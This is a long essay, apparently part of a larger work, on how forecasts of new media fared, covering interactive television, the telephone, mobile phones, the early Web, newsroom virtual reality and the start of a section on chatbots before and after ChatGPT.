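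Mark Stahlman, an analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *Infobahn Still a Distant Prospect*, also doubted that the Orlando system would become affordable any time soon. He was right about that, but his argument that people like to leave home to shop and rent videos has held up badly, since Americans now do a great deal of both at home.

Forrester's 1995 report predicted that home interactivity would centre on the personal computer and the Internet, and this held up well for the following decade. Four years later the firm was much more optimistic about television. *Advertisers Want Their ITV* (1999) reports the firm's forecast that interactive television would bring in $20 billion by 2004, including $7 billion from commerce. But American viewers showed little interest in interrupting a programme to buy a sweater an actor was wearing.

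These cases support Stipp's view that the television forecasts of the 1990s failed because of identifiable mistakes. GTE treated what people said in a focus group as evidence of what they would do, and Frost & Sullivan mixed an old market with a new one. SRI was an exception, using a fairly simple method that started from what households already did.

### Recording, video on demand and streaming

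People did get much of what the Orlando families had, but later and through other systems. Digital video recorders let viewers pause and replay programmes without the cable company having to store them on a central computer. Your Choice TV, which sold recently broadcast programmes for 99 cents between 1994 and 1998, had struggled because its customers wanted programmes from every network and it couldn't persuade enough networks to take part. Recorders avoided this problem because they worked with any channel the household received. They still spread slowly for about five years, until cable and satellite companies began building them into their boxes in 2004.

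Video on demand returned once it became cheaper. Multichannel News' *VOD Returns to Fast-Forward* reports that the prices of important components fell by as much as 75 to 90 percent. Next TV's *FSN's Digital Legacy, 10 Years Later* (2004), written by a former executive on the Orlando project, reports that Time Warner had more than 1.4 million video-on-demand subscribers by 2004. That was less than a fifth of the 7.65 million homes that Feige had planned to reach by 1998, but the demand was real, with the average customer using the service 24 times a month.

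Streaming over the Internet needed no special network, because households had bought broadband connections for other reasons and any company could offer programmes over them. Nielsen (2026), the audience-measurement firm, found that streaming accounted for 48.6 percent of American television viewing in May 2026. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*, reports that the share reached 49.6 percent in August. Total viewing fell that month after the football World Cup, and streaming usually rises in summer, so the August figure may slightly overstate the normal share.

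The promoters were therefore right that people wanted to choose what to watch and when. This was not very hard to predict, since Americans were already spending about $18 billion a year renting and buying videos. The promoters were also right that people would shop and bank from home, though most did so on computers. They were much less successful with interactive advertising, which Feige's business plan relied on.

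Cost doesn't fully explain why these services arrived by another route. Kim argues that Time Warner and Bell Atlantic wanted to control both the network and what it carried, and that people who call interactive television a technical or business failure overlook this. Former Orlando staff partly agree. They recall that outside producers came to prefer the Internet, with its open standards, to a closed cable system. They also credit the project with teaching Time Warner how to sell broadband and digital cable, though an outsider would probably judge it less favourably.

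In 1995 Kip Parent, a digital-industry figure profiled by Edge.org, said that interactive television had "imploded" but would probably merge with the Web over broadband connections. His prediction, recorded by Elon University, was right about how interactive television would arrive but gave no date. The same year Ray Smith, the head of Bell Atlantic, predicted that within five years viewers would choose when to watch programmes instead of following the networks' schedules. By 2000, digital recorders had only just gone on sale, and Smith's own service had been gone for about three years.

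## Predictions that were too low: the telephone, the mobile phone and the Web

Forecasters have sometimes expected far too little of products that later reached nearly everyone. *When Media Are New* lists the telephone, the video recorder, the answering machine, the mobile phone, the personal computer and the Web among them. The opposite mistake is more common, as when forecasters expected far too much of videotex and interactive television. Some stories about low predictions have been exaggerated in retelling, so the original predictions need checking.

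### The telephone

In 1983 Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, published a study of 186 predictions made about the telephone over 65 years, to learn who had foreseen its uses and how. Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet* later summarised his findings and applied his approach to the Web. Most of the telephone predictions concerned whether telephones would be available, how people might use them and what side effects might follow. Few analysed the market. Pool found it hard to say what good forecasters had in common, but the best predictions came from people who considered the technology and the market together.

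The first telephone customers rented telephones in pairs, with a private wire between them. Linking 100 homes this way, so that anyone could call anyone, would take 4,950 wires, one for each pair of homes. If each home has a single wire to a central office, where an operator connects callers, 100 wires are enough. In a letter to British investors in March 1878, Alexander Graham Bell compared such a system to the gas and water pipes that already ran under cities. He expected it to join houses, shops and factories, and later one city to another, though he admitted that it wasn't yet practicable. He was trying to raise money, and he was partly describing something that existed, since the first commercial exchange had opened in Connecticut two months earlier. But he correctly predicted how people would mainly use the telephone for the next century.

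In 1879 William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. It was sensible to point to a cheaper substitute, and British homes were indeed slow to get telephones. But Preece judged the telephone as it was in 1879 and did not account for later improvements.

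Other people expected the telephone to be something like radio. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, a telephone newspaper that Theodore Puskas started in Hungary in 1893 eventually gained more than 6,000 subscribers, who listened to news, share prices, lectures and concerts. Carey and Elton suppose that if Bell had commissioned a forecast of demand, he would have told the forecasters to expect concerts, sermons and important business conversations, though his 1878 letter suggests he would have mentioned other uses too.

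### Did Western Union refuse the telephone?

The most famous doubter of the telephone is William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union. In late 1876, he reportedly refused to buy all of Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. Western Union then had more than 7,000 offices and carried nearly 20 million messages a year. Orton supposedly asked what use the company could make of an "electrical toy", but American Heritage reports the remark only as hearsay.

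The evidence for the offer itself is thin. Thomas Watson, Bell's assistant, who had owned a tenth of the patents, described it in a talk in 1913, nearly forty years later. Carey and Elton cite a history of the telephone published in 1975. The refusal is plausible, but I would put little weight on the exact price and none on the quotation.

Even if Orton did refuse to pay $100,000 for the technology, he may not have been predicting that the telephone would fail. He may have thought Western Union could get it elsewhere. By the end of 1877 Western Union had set up its own telephone company, using inventions by Elisha Gray and Thomas Edison. Western Union left the business in 1879, after Bell's company had sued.

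Some of the other doubters seem more reasonable when quoted in full. Gray wrote to his attorney in 1875 that the talking telegraph had no commercial value "at present", which was true, since nobody had yet sent clear speech down a wire. In 1878 a postal official begged his colleague Theodore Vail not to leave for a telephone company, warning that within a year or two there would be more telephone companies than sewing machine companies. His warning suggests that he expected people to want telephones.

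### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

The most quoted underestimate is a forecast of 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000, which the consultancy McKinsey reportedly made for AT&T in the early 1980s. The United States alone had 106 million by 2000, about 118 times as many.

Accounts disagree about who made this forecast and what area it covered. Carey and Elton and the newsletter *So What?* call it a worldwide forecast. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates it to 1980 and limits it to the United States. The marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia, writing in the mid-1990s, also limit it to the United States but attribute it to AT&T's own Bell Labs. Carey and Elton trace the figure to a 1997 book by Frances Cairncross and an October 1993 article in *The Economist*, which appeared about a decade after the forecast.

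The forecast of 900,000 subscribers by 2000 was more likely for the United States than for the whole world. In the *Fortune* article *Mobile phones*, Leinster (1984) expected nearly a million American subscribers by 1990. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) reports that many early estimates put the American total for 1990 below 1 million, because forecasters assumed that only 1 or 2 percent of people would subscribe. As an American figure, 900,000 by 2000 would have been more pessimistic than these estimates, but not absurdly so. As a worldwide figure, it would have been odd, since Japan and Scandinavia already had working networks.

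The forecast failed long before 2000, whether it was meant for the United States or the world. The United States passed 1 million mobile subscribers less than four years after its first commercial network opened in October 1983. ITU's *World Telecommunication Development Report 1999* (1999) gives a worldwide total of 11 million in 1990.

AT&T handed its mobile business to the local Bell companies when it broke up under a legal settlement. It then paid $16.4 billion in 1992 and 1993 to get back in by buying McCaw, the largest American mobile operator. People usually tell this story to show how much a bad forecast can cost. The low forecast for mobile phones may have made it easier for AT&T to leave the business, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AT&T left as part of the settlement.

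### Forecasts that stayed too low after takeoff

Forecasters kept guessing too low for a decade after mobile phones were clearly selling, which is more surprising than a bad forecast made before anyone had bought a product. Tim Kelly, an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, collected forecasts from the trade press and called the period "a decade of getting it wrong" in *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996).

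| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leinster: nearly 1 million American subscribers by 1990, even if prices did not fall | 1984 | 5 million |
| Three organisations: 11.5, 16 and 20 million European subscribers by 2000 | 1991–92 | More than 19 million by mid-1995 |
| Motorola: 100 million subscribers worldwide by 2000 | 1991–92 | More than 300 million by the end of 1998 |
| Five organisations: 200 to 350 million worldwide by 2000 | 1995 | More than 600 million |

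The 1990 figure comes from Worldmapper, and the 600 million is a forecast for the end of 2000 from the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (2000). Leinster deserves some leniency because he offered his figure as a minimum and thought prices were unlikely to stay where they were. The 1995 forecasters, who included Motorola again, AT&T and the ITU itself, had a dozen years of sales data, but their highest forecast was more than 40 percent too low.

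Kelly has a good explanation for part of this. Growth in mobile phones slowed around 1990 and sped up again from early 1993 in nearly every country. A forecaster who fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve in 1992 would have taken the slowdown as a sign that the market was filling up. But in Hong Kong the operators had run short of network capacity. In the Philippines new competitors cut prices. In Japan the government opened up the sale of handsets in April 1994, new operators entered, and subscriptions grew by 87 percent in 1995. In terms of the Bass model, the market potential, m, kept growing.

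Low forecasts may also have survived because managers seldom have to explain a forecast they beat. Operators easily exceeded the targets in their business plans, though Kelly notes that low forecasts sometimes left customers short of handsets and network capacity.

### Emergency calls and later uses

Carey and Elton think the analysts who made the 900,000 forecast saw the mobile phone mainly as a tool for emergency calls. The newsletter So What? attributes the low forecast to bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high cost. These explanations are compatible, since few people would have paid early prices to make less urgent calls. In 1984 a car phone cost about $2,500 with installation, and the only portable phone cost more than $4,000. Chicago's network charged $22 a month plus 22 to 38 cents a minute.

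The analysts were right that safety would be one of the main uses of mobile phones, but they wrongly assumed that only people with an urgent need would buy one. In 1989 more than 90 percent of American subscribers were men. By 1997 more than half were women, many of whom wanted a phone in case their car broke down or they felt in danger.

Some other uses were commercial. Carey and Elton describe a repairman whose answering machine recorded mostly clicks, because callers hung up and tried the next repair service in the directory. A mobile phone let him take those calls, and the extra work more than covered the phone's cost. As prices fell, people began calling just to keep in touch. Sheth and Sisodia report that personal users bought 25 percent of the mobile phones sold in the United States in 1988 and made up about 47 percent of customers by 1994. By then the cheapest handsets cost less than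 $100, and the average monthly bill had fallen from $197 in 1985 to about $70.

Text messaging became the most popular new use of the mobile phone, though nobody had planned for that. The designers of GSM, the European digital standard, included it as a minor feature that operators could use to contact business customers. Teenagers adopted it because it was cheap and their parents couldn't overhear. In 2000, people in Finland sent nearly a billion text messages, about 200 per inhabitant.

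A few people made better predictions in 1984. Jerry Taylor, who ran the mobile subsidiary of the telephone company MCI, told *Fortune* that the future lay with phones people could take on a flight from New York to Washington. Martin Cooper, who had developed Motorola's portable phone, thought portables might cost as little as $1,000 within five years. Both had a stake in the business, so their optimism alone proves little. But they considered how people would use a phone and how fast its price would fall, the combination Pool had recommended a year earlier.

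### The Web in 1995

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had been online for two decades, wrote in *Newsweek* that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that no computer network would change how government works. He mocked a prediction by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the Internet. Stoll complained, fairly at the time, that the Internet had no trustworthy way to send money, that its useful information was buried among rubbish, and that online shops had no salespeople. Amazon started selling books that July, and within a few years better search engines and secure card payments had solved many of these problems.

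Like the mobile phone analysts, Stoll treated the faults of an early version as permanent. He did better on education, writing in the same article that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, much as Darrow had written about radio in 1932.

Robert Metcalfe, the co-inventor of Ethernet, the usual technology for connecting office computers, wrote in the magazine *InfoWorld* in December 1995 that the Internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. He promised to eat his words if it didn't. The Internet had some bad failures that year, including a 19-hour breakdown at America Online, but it kept growing. In 1997 he blended the column with some liquid and ate it in front of a conference audience. Metcalfe mainly doubted that the network could cope with its own growth, though people often list him with Stoll as someone who underestimated the Web.

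Most of the predictions Book and Frontani collected were much more hopeful. With students at Elon University, they catalogued 244 predictions that appeared between 1993 and 1995, mainly in *The New York Times*, *Wired* and Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. They didn't score the predictions, because most were too vague to measure. Their sources favour enthusiasts, since *Wired* often hired people in the industry to write about it.

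A few predictions included numbers. Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000. Vinton Cerf, one of the Internet's designers, predicted in 1992 that there would be 100 million American users by the end of the decade, and in 1994 that there would be 300 million worldwide. In 2000 about 117 million Americans were online, and estimates for the world range from about 360 million to just over 400 million. Cerf's forecasts were close, though somewhat low, while Negroponte's was more than double the actual number.

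The hopes that came true were mostly about ordinary tasks, such as checking a bank account or buying an airline ticket. An engineer, Bob Smith, told *Wired* that living without the network in 2015 would be like living without electricity, which was nearly true in rich countries. He also predicted that violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be a permanent feature of life, which does not fit the world of 2015 well. The writers John Perry Barlow and Esther Dyson hoped that the free exchange of information would help people find the truth, which now looks naive. Among the fears, the warning that the Internet would not protect people's privacy has proved the most accurate.

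### Looking for the modest rival

The Web and the mobile phone eventually justified much of the excitement about them, but a plainer service often succeeds first. Carey and Elton advise forecasters who hear about an exciting new service to look "in the shadows" around it for a duller one that offers much of the same value at a lower cost. In the cases they compare, all the publicised services that reached the market disappointed, while every plainer counterpart did at least moderately well. They think the promoters often understood what people needed but underestimated how hard it would be to build an easy-to-use version.

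Several cases in their book follow this pattern. In 1980 many people expected the videodisc player to beat the video recorder because its picture was better. But recorders had been on sale for five years, cost much less and could record, and film studios had already released thousands of titles on cassette. In the late 1980s promoters wanted to run optical fibre to every American home, for perhaps $1,000 each. Engineers then compressed data so that some of the promised services could run over the basic digital telephone lines of the time. Text messages, though limited to 160 characters, became far more popular than email on mobile phones, and the ordinary mobile phone likewise beat the satellite phone.

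The advice to bet on the modest rival works better over two or three years than over twenty, especially while the exciting service is still expensive. In 1990 the exciting service was the mobile phone, and its modest rivals included the pager and Telepoint, a cheap cordless phone that worked only near public base stations. Pagers sold well for years, and Kelly notes that Telepoint succeeded in Hong Kong and Singapore but failed in Britain. Once mobile phones became cheap, they overtook both.

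### Falling prices, new uses and other users

The telephone, the mobile phone and the Web all became cheaper, and people found uses for them that the designers had not planned. They also became more valuable as more people joined. Ten subscribers can form 45 different pairs and 100 subscribers can form 4,950, so a tenfold increase in subscribers gives 110 times as many possible connections. According to Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, a network's value grows in proportion to the number of possible connections. The law exaggerates the gain, because nobody wants to talk to everyone. Carey and Elton point out that three or four friends were enough to get someone started with texting.

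The value of a mobile network also depends on how many people leave their phones on. American mobile subscribers paid for incoming calls as well as outgoing ones, so in the 1990s many kept their phones switched off. If 100 people own phones but only 20 leave them on, there are 1,980 possible pairs of caller and recipient instead of 9,900. In most of Europe the caller paid, so people left their phones on and the network was worth more to everyone.

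These effects reinforce each other. A lower price brings in more users, which makes the service more useful, and some of them find new uses for it. A forecaster who assumes that the price, the uses or the number of other users will stay the same will therefore guess too low.

As with MP3 players, a new service need not grow at the expense of an old one. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of railways, which people expected to make horses redundant. The number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, partly because people needed them to get goods to the station. Kelly found a similar pattern in the Nordic countries, where the number of new fixed telephone lines fell as mobile phones spread between 1988 and 1992, but then both grew together.

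Promoters of failed products can make the same argument. The makers of the Picturephone could also hope that prices would fall and that each new customer would make the service more useful to the others, but it never had enough customers to start this process. The forecasters of 1991 had much better evidence, because more than 10 million people were already paying for mobile phones.

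## Virtual-reality news: what newsrooms produced and what audiences used

Many news executives had been slow to take the Web seriously and had lost readers and advertising to it. When large companies began investing in virtual reality (VR), some of those executives were determined not to be late again. Paul Cheung, who ran digital news production at the Associated Press, saw a chance for the industry to "stay current and ahead of the curve". Learning from a missed success is sensible, but the same reasoning would have led a publisher in 1980 to invest in videotex, which failed in most countries.

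### Headsets and 360-degree video

In headset VR, a display covers the wearer's eyes, sensors track head movements, and a computer redraws the scene as the wearer turns. The best systems also let people walk around inside the scene. When VR works well, wearers get a strong feeling of being somewhere else, which developers call "presence".

*360-degree video* is simpler. A camera films in every direction at once, and the viewer can look around from the spot where the camera stood but can't move from it. People can watch it in a headset, or without one by turning a phone or dragging the picture with a mouse. A cardboard viewer that held a phone in front of two lenses served as a basic headset and often cost less than $10.

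In *VR for News*, a 2017 Reuters Institute report, Zillah Watson found that most of what news organisations called VR was 360-degree video, and that audiences were most likely to see it on a phone or in a browser. A publisher could therefore report a large VR audience even if no one had worn a headset.

### What newsrooms made, and why

In January 2012 Nonny de la Peña, a former *Newsweek* reporter, showed *Hunger in Los Angeles* at the Sundance film festival. It put viewers in the queue at a food bank as a man collapsed from a diabetic attack, and some came out crying. As Doyle, Gelman and Gill (2016) recount in *Viewing the Future?*, her 19-year-old intern, Palmer Luckey, had designed the goggles and held them together with duct tape. Luckey then founded the headset company Oculus. In March 2014, before Oculus had sold a consumer headset, Facebook agreed to buy it for $2 billion.

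The *Des Moines Register* released a VR story about an Iowa farming family in September 2014. In November 2015 the *New York Times* launched a VR app with a film about three refugee children, and began sending 1.3 million cardboard viewers to its subscribers. The BBC published a 360-degree film from a migrant camp in northern France, and later one of Paris after the terrorist attacks, shot and released in a single afternoon. Doyle and colleagues counted around 60 VR projects by about 12 news organisations in 2015. The *Guardian* set up a two-person VR team the next year. The *New York Times* went furthest, publishing a new 360-degree video every day from November 2016.

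Watson interviewed more than 20 people who worked on VR at news organisations. They talked about curiosity, younger audiences and possible new revenue, but above all about being first and looking innovative. According to Digiday's *VR hype has been replaced by AR hype among publishers*, Francesca Panetta, who edited the *Guardian*'s VR studio, wrote that new technology was always risky but "for me, the risk is not doing this".

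Technology companies also paid for some of the work. Google supplied the cardboard viewers for the *New York Times* and funded news apps for Daydream, its system for watching VR on a phone. Samsung backed the newspaper's daily videos. These companies needed something for people to watch on their headsets, so their funding was not independent evidence that audiences wanted VR news. Watson's report has a similar weakness. The Reuters Institute published it with support from Google, and Watson led the BBC's VR experiments, though she disclosed that role and did not use the BBC as a case study. She warned that it "could easily be ten years" before VR news delivered, but still advised large, financially secure organisations to bet on it.

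### What the 2016 forecasts counted

Editors could also point to market forecasts. Doyle and colleagues cited predictions that up to 34 million headsets would be sold in 2020 and that the market for virtual and augmented reality would be worth $150 billion that year. *Augmented reality* (AR) lays digital images over a view of the real world.

Early in 2016 several firms published forecasts. The investment bank Goldman Sachs gave three scenarios for VR and AR combined in 2025. Its base case was $80 billion, made up of $45 billion for headsets and $35 billion for software, with 125 million headsets shipped that year. Its fast case was $182 billion and its slow case $23 billion. Fortune (2016) reported that the research firm SuperData forecast $5.1 billion for 2016 alone and that another firm, Tractica, expected people to buy more than 200 million consumer headsets by 2020. The consultancy Deloitte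 was far more cautious, giving its *Virtual reality (VR)* (2016) the subtitle "a billion dollar niche". That December the market-research firm IDC (2016) forecast 76 million headsets for 2020, and in March 2017 IDC's *Worldwide Augmented and Virtual Reality Headset Market Expected to Grow* put the 2021 figure at 99.4 million.

| Forecast | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte: 2.5 million headsets and $1 billion in 2016 | VR headsets for consoles, computers and high-end phones, plus content | 6.3 million and $1.8 billion |
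| SuperData: 11 million headsets, 27.1 million cardboard-type viewers and $5.1 billion in 2016 | VR headsets and viewers of every kind | 6.3 million headsets, leaving out cardboard, and $1.8 billion |
| Tractica: over 200 million headsets by 2020 | Consumer VR headsets, all years added together | Probably fewer than 60 million |
| IDC: 76 million headsets in 2020 | VR and AR headsets in one year | About 5.8 million |
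| IDC: 99.4 million headsets in 2021 | VR and AR headsets in one year | 11.2 million |
| Goldman Sachs: 125 million headsets in 2025 | VR and AR headsets in one year | About 4.2 million |

The 2016 results come from SuperData's own later count, which D'Angelo (2017) published in *SuperData* and which excludes cardboard viewers. Counts for that year vary enough to support calling it either a success or a failure. IDC counted 10.1 million headsets, and the research firm Strategy Analytics, according to TechPowerUp, counted more than 30 million, including Google Cardboard.

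Deloitte's forecast of total headset sales was too low, but its forecast for expensive headsets was right. It expected sales of 1 million to 1.75 million headsets that plug into a console or computer, and the three main models sold 1.42 million. It missed the popularity of Samsung's Gear VR, a $99 phone holder, which sold 4.5 million. SuperData overestimated sales of PC headsets, expecting 6.6 million, about ten times as many as the two main models sold.

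Deloitte's reasoning was also good. It estimated that only about 30 million consoles and 7 million PCs would be able to run the better headsets by the end of 2016. It also warned that people who queue for hours at a trade fair for a free trial are unlike the general public, and may not spend $300 to $500 of their own money afterwards. But forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting nine, and Deloitte thought VR might earn tens of billions of dollars in the medium term.

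Tractica's forecast is harder to score because it adds several years together. IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021* reported a record total for that year, but five years at that level would come to only 56 million headsets. The forecast would still be too high if it included cardboard viewers. Strategy Analytics estimated that people acquired 30 million devices of all kinds in 2016, and five years at that rate would come to 150 million. Tractica also forecast $21.8 billion of revenue in 2020, or about $3,700 for each headset that IDC counted that year.

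Tractica did better on a narrower question. It estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the 36 million people who then owned a PlayStation 4, or about 3.6 million to 5.4 million people, might buy Sony's headset. Sony sold around five million, though many more people owned the console by then.

Goldman Sachs's base case was about 30 times too high. *With attention shifting to AI smart glasses, VR faces another reality check* (2026) gives IDC's 2025 figures as just under 4 million "mixed reality" headsets, which can show the room as well as a virtual scene, and about 200,000 VR-only headsets. Glasses that display a large virtual screen bring the total to about 5.5 million. With every kind of smart glasses included, even Meta's Ray-Bans, most of which have no display, the total is just under 15 million, less than an eighth of the forecast.

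Revenue was also below the slow case, which included $15 billion from headsets. In 2024 Meta earned about $2.9 billion from headsets and Apple about $1.4 billion, according to AllMind's *Apple, Meta ship significantly fewer VR headsets in 2025*. IDC estimated that shipments of VR and mixed-reality headsets fell by around 43 percent in 2025, while Counterpoint Research's *Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker* estimated a 28 percent fall for VR headsets. Goldman's base case assumed much slower adoption than for smartphones or tablets, which its analysts probably considered cautious. But smartphones and tablets were two of the fastest successes in consumer electronics, and a product can spread far more slowly than both and still sell much better than VR did.

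Forecasts for headsets are still too high. Early in 2026, IDC expected mixed-reality shipments to recover to 6 million that year. By mid-2026, after Meta had raised its prices to cover the cost of memory chips, IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* forecast a 27 percent fall, to about 3 million, instead.

### What audiences did

Newsrooms knew very little about their VR audiences. In September 2015, ten organisations answered a questionnaire for the USA Today Network and the Knight Foundation, mostly with anecdotes about how moved or amazed people were. Niko Chauls, who led VR at the USA Today Network, later told Watson that he had been too dazzled the first few times to care what he was watching. Because of this novelty effect, reactions at a festival or in a newsroom are poor evidence of what people will watch at home.

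The evidence from homes was less encouraging. D'Angelo reports that the average session in 2016 lasted seven minutes on a phone-based headset and 12 on an expensive one. News documentaries in 360 degrees usually ran five to 15 minutes, so many sessions would have ended before the film did. A BBC and Ipsos MORI study of people using VR at home found that headsets were clumsy and that users struggled to find anything to watch. The Flemish public broadcaster VRT concluded from its tests that its audience wasn't ready. A couple of producers joked to Watson that news organisations were mostly making 360-degree video for each other.

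The Swiss newspaper *Blick* got more than 10 million YouTube views for a 360-degree film shot from a fighter jet's cockpit, while other 360-degree news videos got a few hundred. Most YouTube viewers needed no headset, and a film of a jet flying in formation would probably be popular in any format.

Supporters also predicted that VR would increase empathy. The film-maker Chris Milk called it "the ultimate empathy machine" in 2015, and others hoped it would make audiences care more about refugees or prisoners. When Watson asked newsrooms two years later which stories worked in VR, nobody mentioned empathy. Marcelle Hopkins, who ran the daily videos at the *New York Times*, said empathy wasn't part of the paper's agenda.

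The BBC's dedicated VR hub, which Watson led and which had funding for two years, closed in October 2019. Mayhew (2019), in *BBC steps back from virtual reality storytelling with closure of expert hub*, counted fewer than 20 VR productions since 2016. *The Times* reported that they had drawn "tiny audiences", according to Meyer (2019) in *A Big Supporter of Virtual Reality Content Just Backed Away*. The BBC declined to give figures, so nobody outside the BBC can check this. Google stopped selling its Daydream headset in the same week, and Samsung had already left Gear VR support out of its latest phone. Phone-based VR drained the battery, and people couldn't use the phone for anything else while it was in the headset.

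Other publishers had already cut back. The *Guardian* published nothing in VR after July 2018, and Gannett, which owns *USA Today*, ended its VR series that year after two seasons. Michael Kuntz, a Gannett executive, told Digiday that too few people had taken up VR for the company's bet on it to succeed.

*Immersive Journalism after the VR Hype from Media Professionals' Perspective* (2024), based on interviews with 13 people who had worked in the field, gives a different direct cause, the end of funding from technology companies. The two explanations are compatible, because Google and Samsung had little reason to fund news for headsets that weren't selling. The interviews show how much production had depended on outside money, but they can't show whether audiences would have come if the money had lasted, since all 13 people were on the producing side.

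### Jesse Schell's forty predictions

Jesse Schell, who runs a game studio and worked on VR at Disney in the 1990s, made 40 predictions at the end of 2015 about where VR would be by 2025. He revised some of them for a talk in March 2016. In January 2026, heise's *Ten Years of Virtual Reality* reviewed the predictions but didn't give a total score.

Schell's worst miss was on sales. He expected people to buy a billion portable headsets by 2022, and his other predictions suggest how he got there. He thought the industry would sell 8 million gaming headsets by the end of 2017, and four phone-based ones for each of those, or 32 million. He also thought sales would double every year until the market was full. Doubling 32 million five times gives 1,024 million at the end of 2022. But phone-based headsets had disappeared by about 2019. Schell believed gamers were bored and wanted something new,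 but they mostly kept to their old habits, and VR still earns less than 1 percent of the games industry's revenue.

He also overestimated the fuss VR would cause. He expected that by the end of 2017 there would be regular news reports of VR addiction and at least one rampage that the media blamed on a VR game. He was also wrong about how many people would record family memories in VR.

His technical predictions were much better. He said that by 2022 most VR revenue would come from headsets that needed neither a phone nor a computer. Heise judges that this happened in 2020, when Meta released the Quest 2. He correctly expected headsets with eye tracking. He also expected that by 2025 most AR would show the wearer camera video of the room with digital images added, which is now the main kind of portable AR. He predicted a new type of game made for VR by the end of 2018. *Beat Saber*, in which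 players slice blocks in time to music, came out that year and started a genre of fitness games.

Some of these predictions count as hits only if judged generously. Schell predicted that there would be no wired systems by 2025, and heise calls this largely true because they are now a small minority. He also predicted that social experiences would bring in most VR revenue. Heise credits him with predicting that social apps would dominate, but cites no revenue figures.

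Schell predicted well what headsets would be like and what their owners would do with them, but he predicted badly how many people would own one. Hardware is easier for an expert to predict because engineers' plans and component prices give some idea of where it is going, and because a few companies decide on features such as whether a headset has a cable. Sales depend on the separate decisions of millions of people. Most of his technical predictions were about shares and features, not the size of the market, so they could come true with a few million headsets in use.

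### Would people with headsets have watched the news?

Schell's 40 predictions did not include people watching news in a headset. The closest was that documentaries would be the first VR films to win major awards. Goldman Sachs also left news out of its software market forecast, which it divided among nine uses, including property sales and the military. Tractica expected games to account for 84 percent of VR content revenue in 2020. An editor who quoted these firms was treating a prediction that headsets would sell as evidence that people would want journalism on them.

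Some newsrooms understood this. Jarrard Cole of the *Wall Street Journal* told Watson that he didn't imagine anyone buying a headset to watch the news. He hoped that people who had bought one for other reasons would come across good stories. VR news would then depend on headsets people already owned, much as the Web depended on modems that came with new computers.

The Digital Production Partnership, a British industry body founded by the BBC, ITV and Channel 4, was the most accurate on this point. In early 2017 it predicted that VR would have its greatest impact on gaming, training and branded content, and that broadcasters would keep using 360-degree video in news and sport because it was cheap and fitted their existing systems. It advised them to wait before doing more. It did not expect wide consumer take-up for two years, and the BBC closed its VR hub more than two and a half years after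 the prediction.

The cardboard viewers came closest to a test of demand for virtual-reality news. The *New York Times* gave them free to 1.3 million subscribers, as the French state had done with Minitel terminals, so price can't explain any lack of interest. But Minitel replaced the paper telephone directory, whereas a subscriber who wanted the news could turn to the paper or its website in less time than it took to put a phone into the viewer. Google Cardboard never caught on widely. The newspaper seems not to have published how many people opened the app a second time, which would have been the most useful figure.

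Headsets became somewhat more common. In early 2017, Watson estimated that around 2 million of the expensive models had been sold in total. The research firm Omdia, according to ICT Business' *Cellular IoT Connectivity Revenue to Exceed $30 Billion in 2030*, estimated that people bought 7.7 million consumer headsets in 2023 and 6.9 million in 2024. If a shortage of headsets had been the only obstacle, news producers should have been returning by then, but the people interviewed for the 2024 study described falling production. This is fairly strong evidence that demand for VR news was weak, but it is not conclusive, because most publishers had left before the better headsets arrived and the owners of those headsets were offered little VR news.

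### What has lasted

Defenders of newsroom VR reasonably argue that the experiments were cheap and worth trying. The *Guardian* began with two people. Mark Thompson, then chief executive of the *New York Times*, presented its first VR films as the sort of "irresponsible, crazy exercise" the company should do more of, which suggests that a forecast had not misled him. Watson argued that VR had led journalists, designers and software developers to work together, and that this would be useful whether or not headsets caught on. Gannett and the publisher McClatchy did move VR staff to AR, which readers could use on phones they already owned.

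Gannett included VR in "The Wall", a package about the US-Mexico border that won a Pulitzer Prize. BBC News planned to keep using 360-degree video, often from drones, after the hub closed. Some of the professionals in the 2024 study were still developing immersive journalism and expected it to have a future. Immersive journalism has therefore survived on a small scale, and the best of it mostly involves 360-degree video, which never depended on headset sales.

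Headsets have found steadier use outside journalism. In February 2026, analysts listed uses that included training staff for dangerous jobs or difficult customers, remote customer support, and collaborating on three-dimensional designs. J. P. Gownder of the research firm Forrester called the current period "another VR winter" and thought the technology might always be a niche. Ramon Llamas of IDC expected it to recover. In mid-2026, his firm forecast that most of the growth would come from lightweight glasses that show a large screen, and that VR-only devices would disappear from the market.

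## Chatbots: the predictions of 2016 and the uptake after 2022

While some newsrooms were filming in 360 degrees in 2016, others were trying out *chatbots*, programs that people exchange messages with. People could use them without a headset, on the phones and messaging apps they already had. Microsoft and Facebook both predicted that year that people would message bots instead of opening apps or phoning companies, but few people did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by late 2026 more than a billion people were using it every week.

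### How the two kinds of chatbot work

The developer of a 2016 bot usually began by listing what customers might want, such as booking a hotel room, cancelling a booking or asking about breakfast. Each item was called an "intent" and had a few example phrases. The software compared a customer's message with the examples, chose the closest intent, picked out details such as the date, and followed a script. Many bots skipped this matching and offered menus. Juniper Research (2017), a British market-research firm, thought bots suited enquiries in which users could "select predefined answers". A customer who asked something the developer had not listed, such as whether the hotel took dogs, got an apology or the wrong script, or was passed to a person.

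ChatGPT and its rivals use a *language model*, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from large amounts of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. They don't have to list the intents, because the model composes a reply to whatever the user types. It can also make up the hotel's policy on dogs, which the older bots couldn't do because they only repeated what a developer had written.

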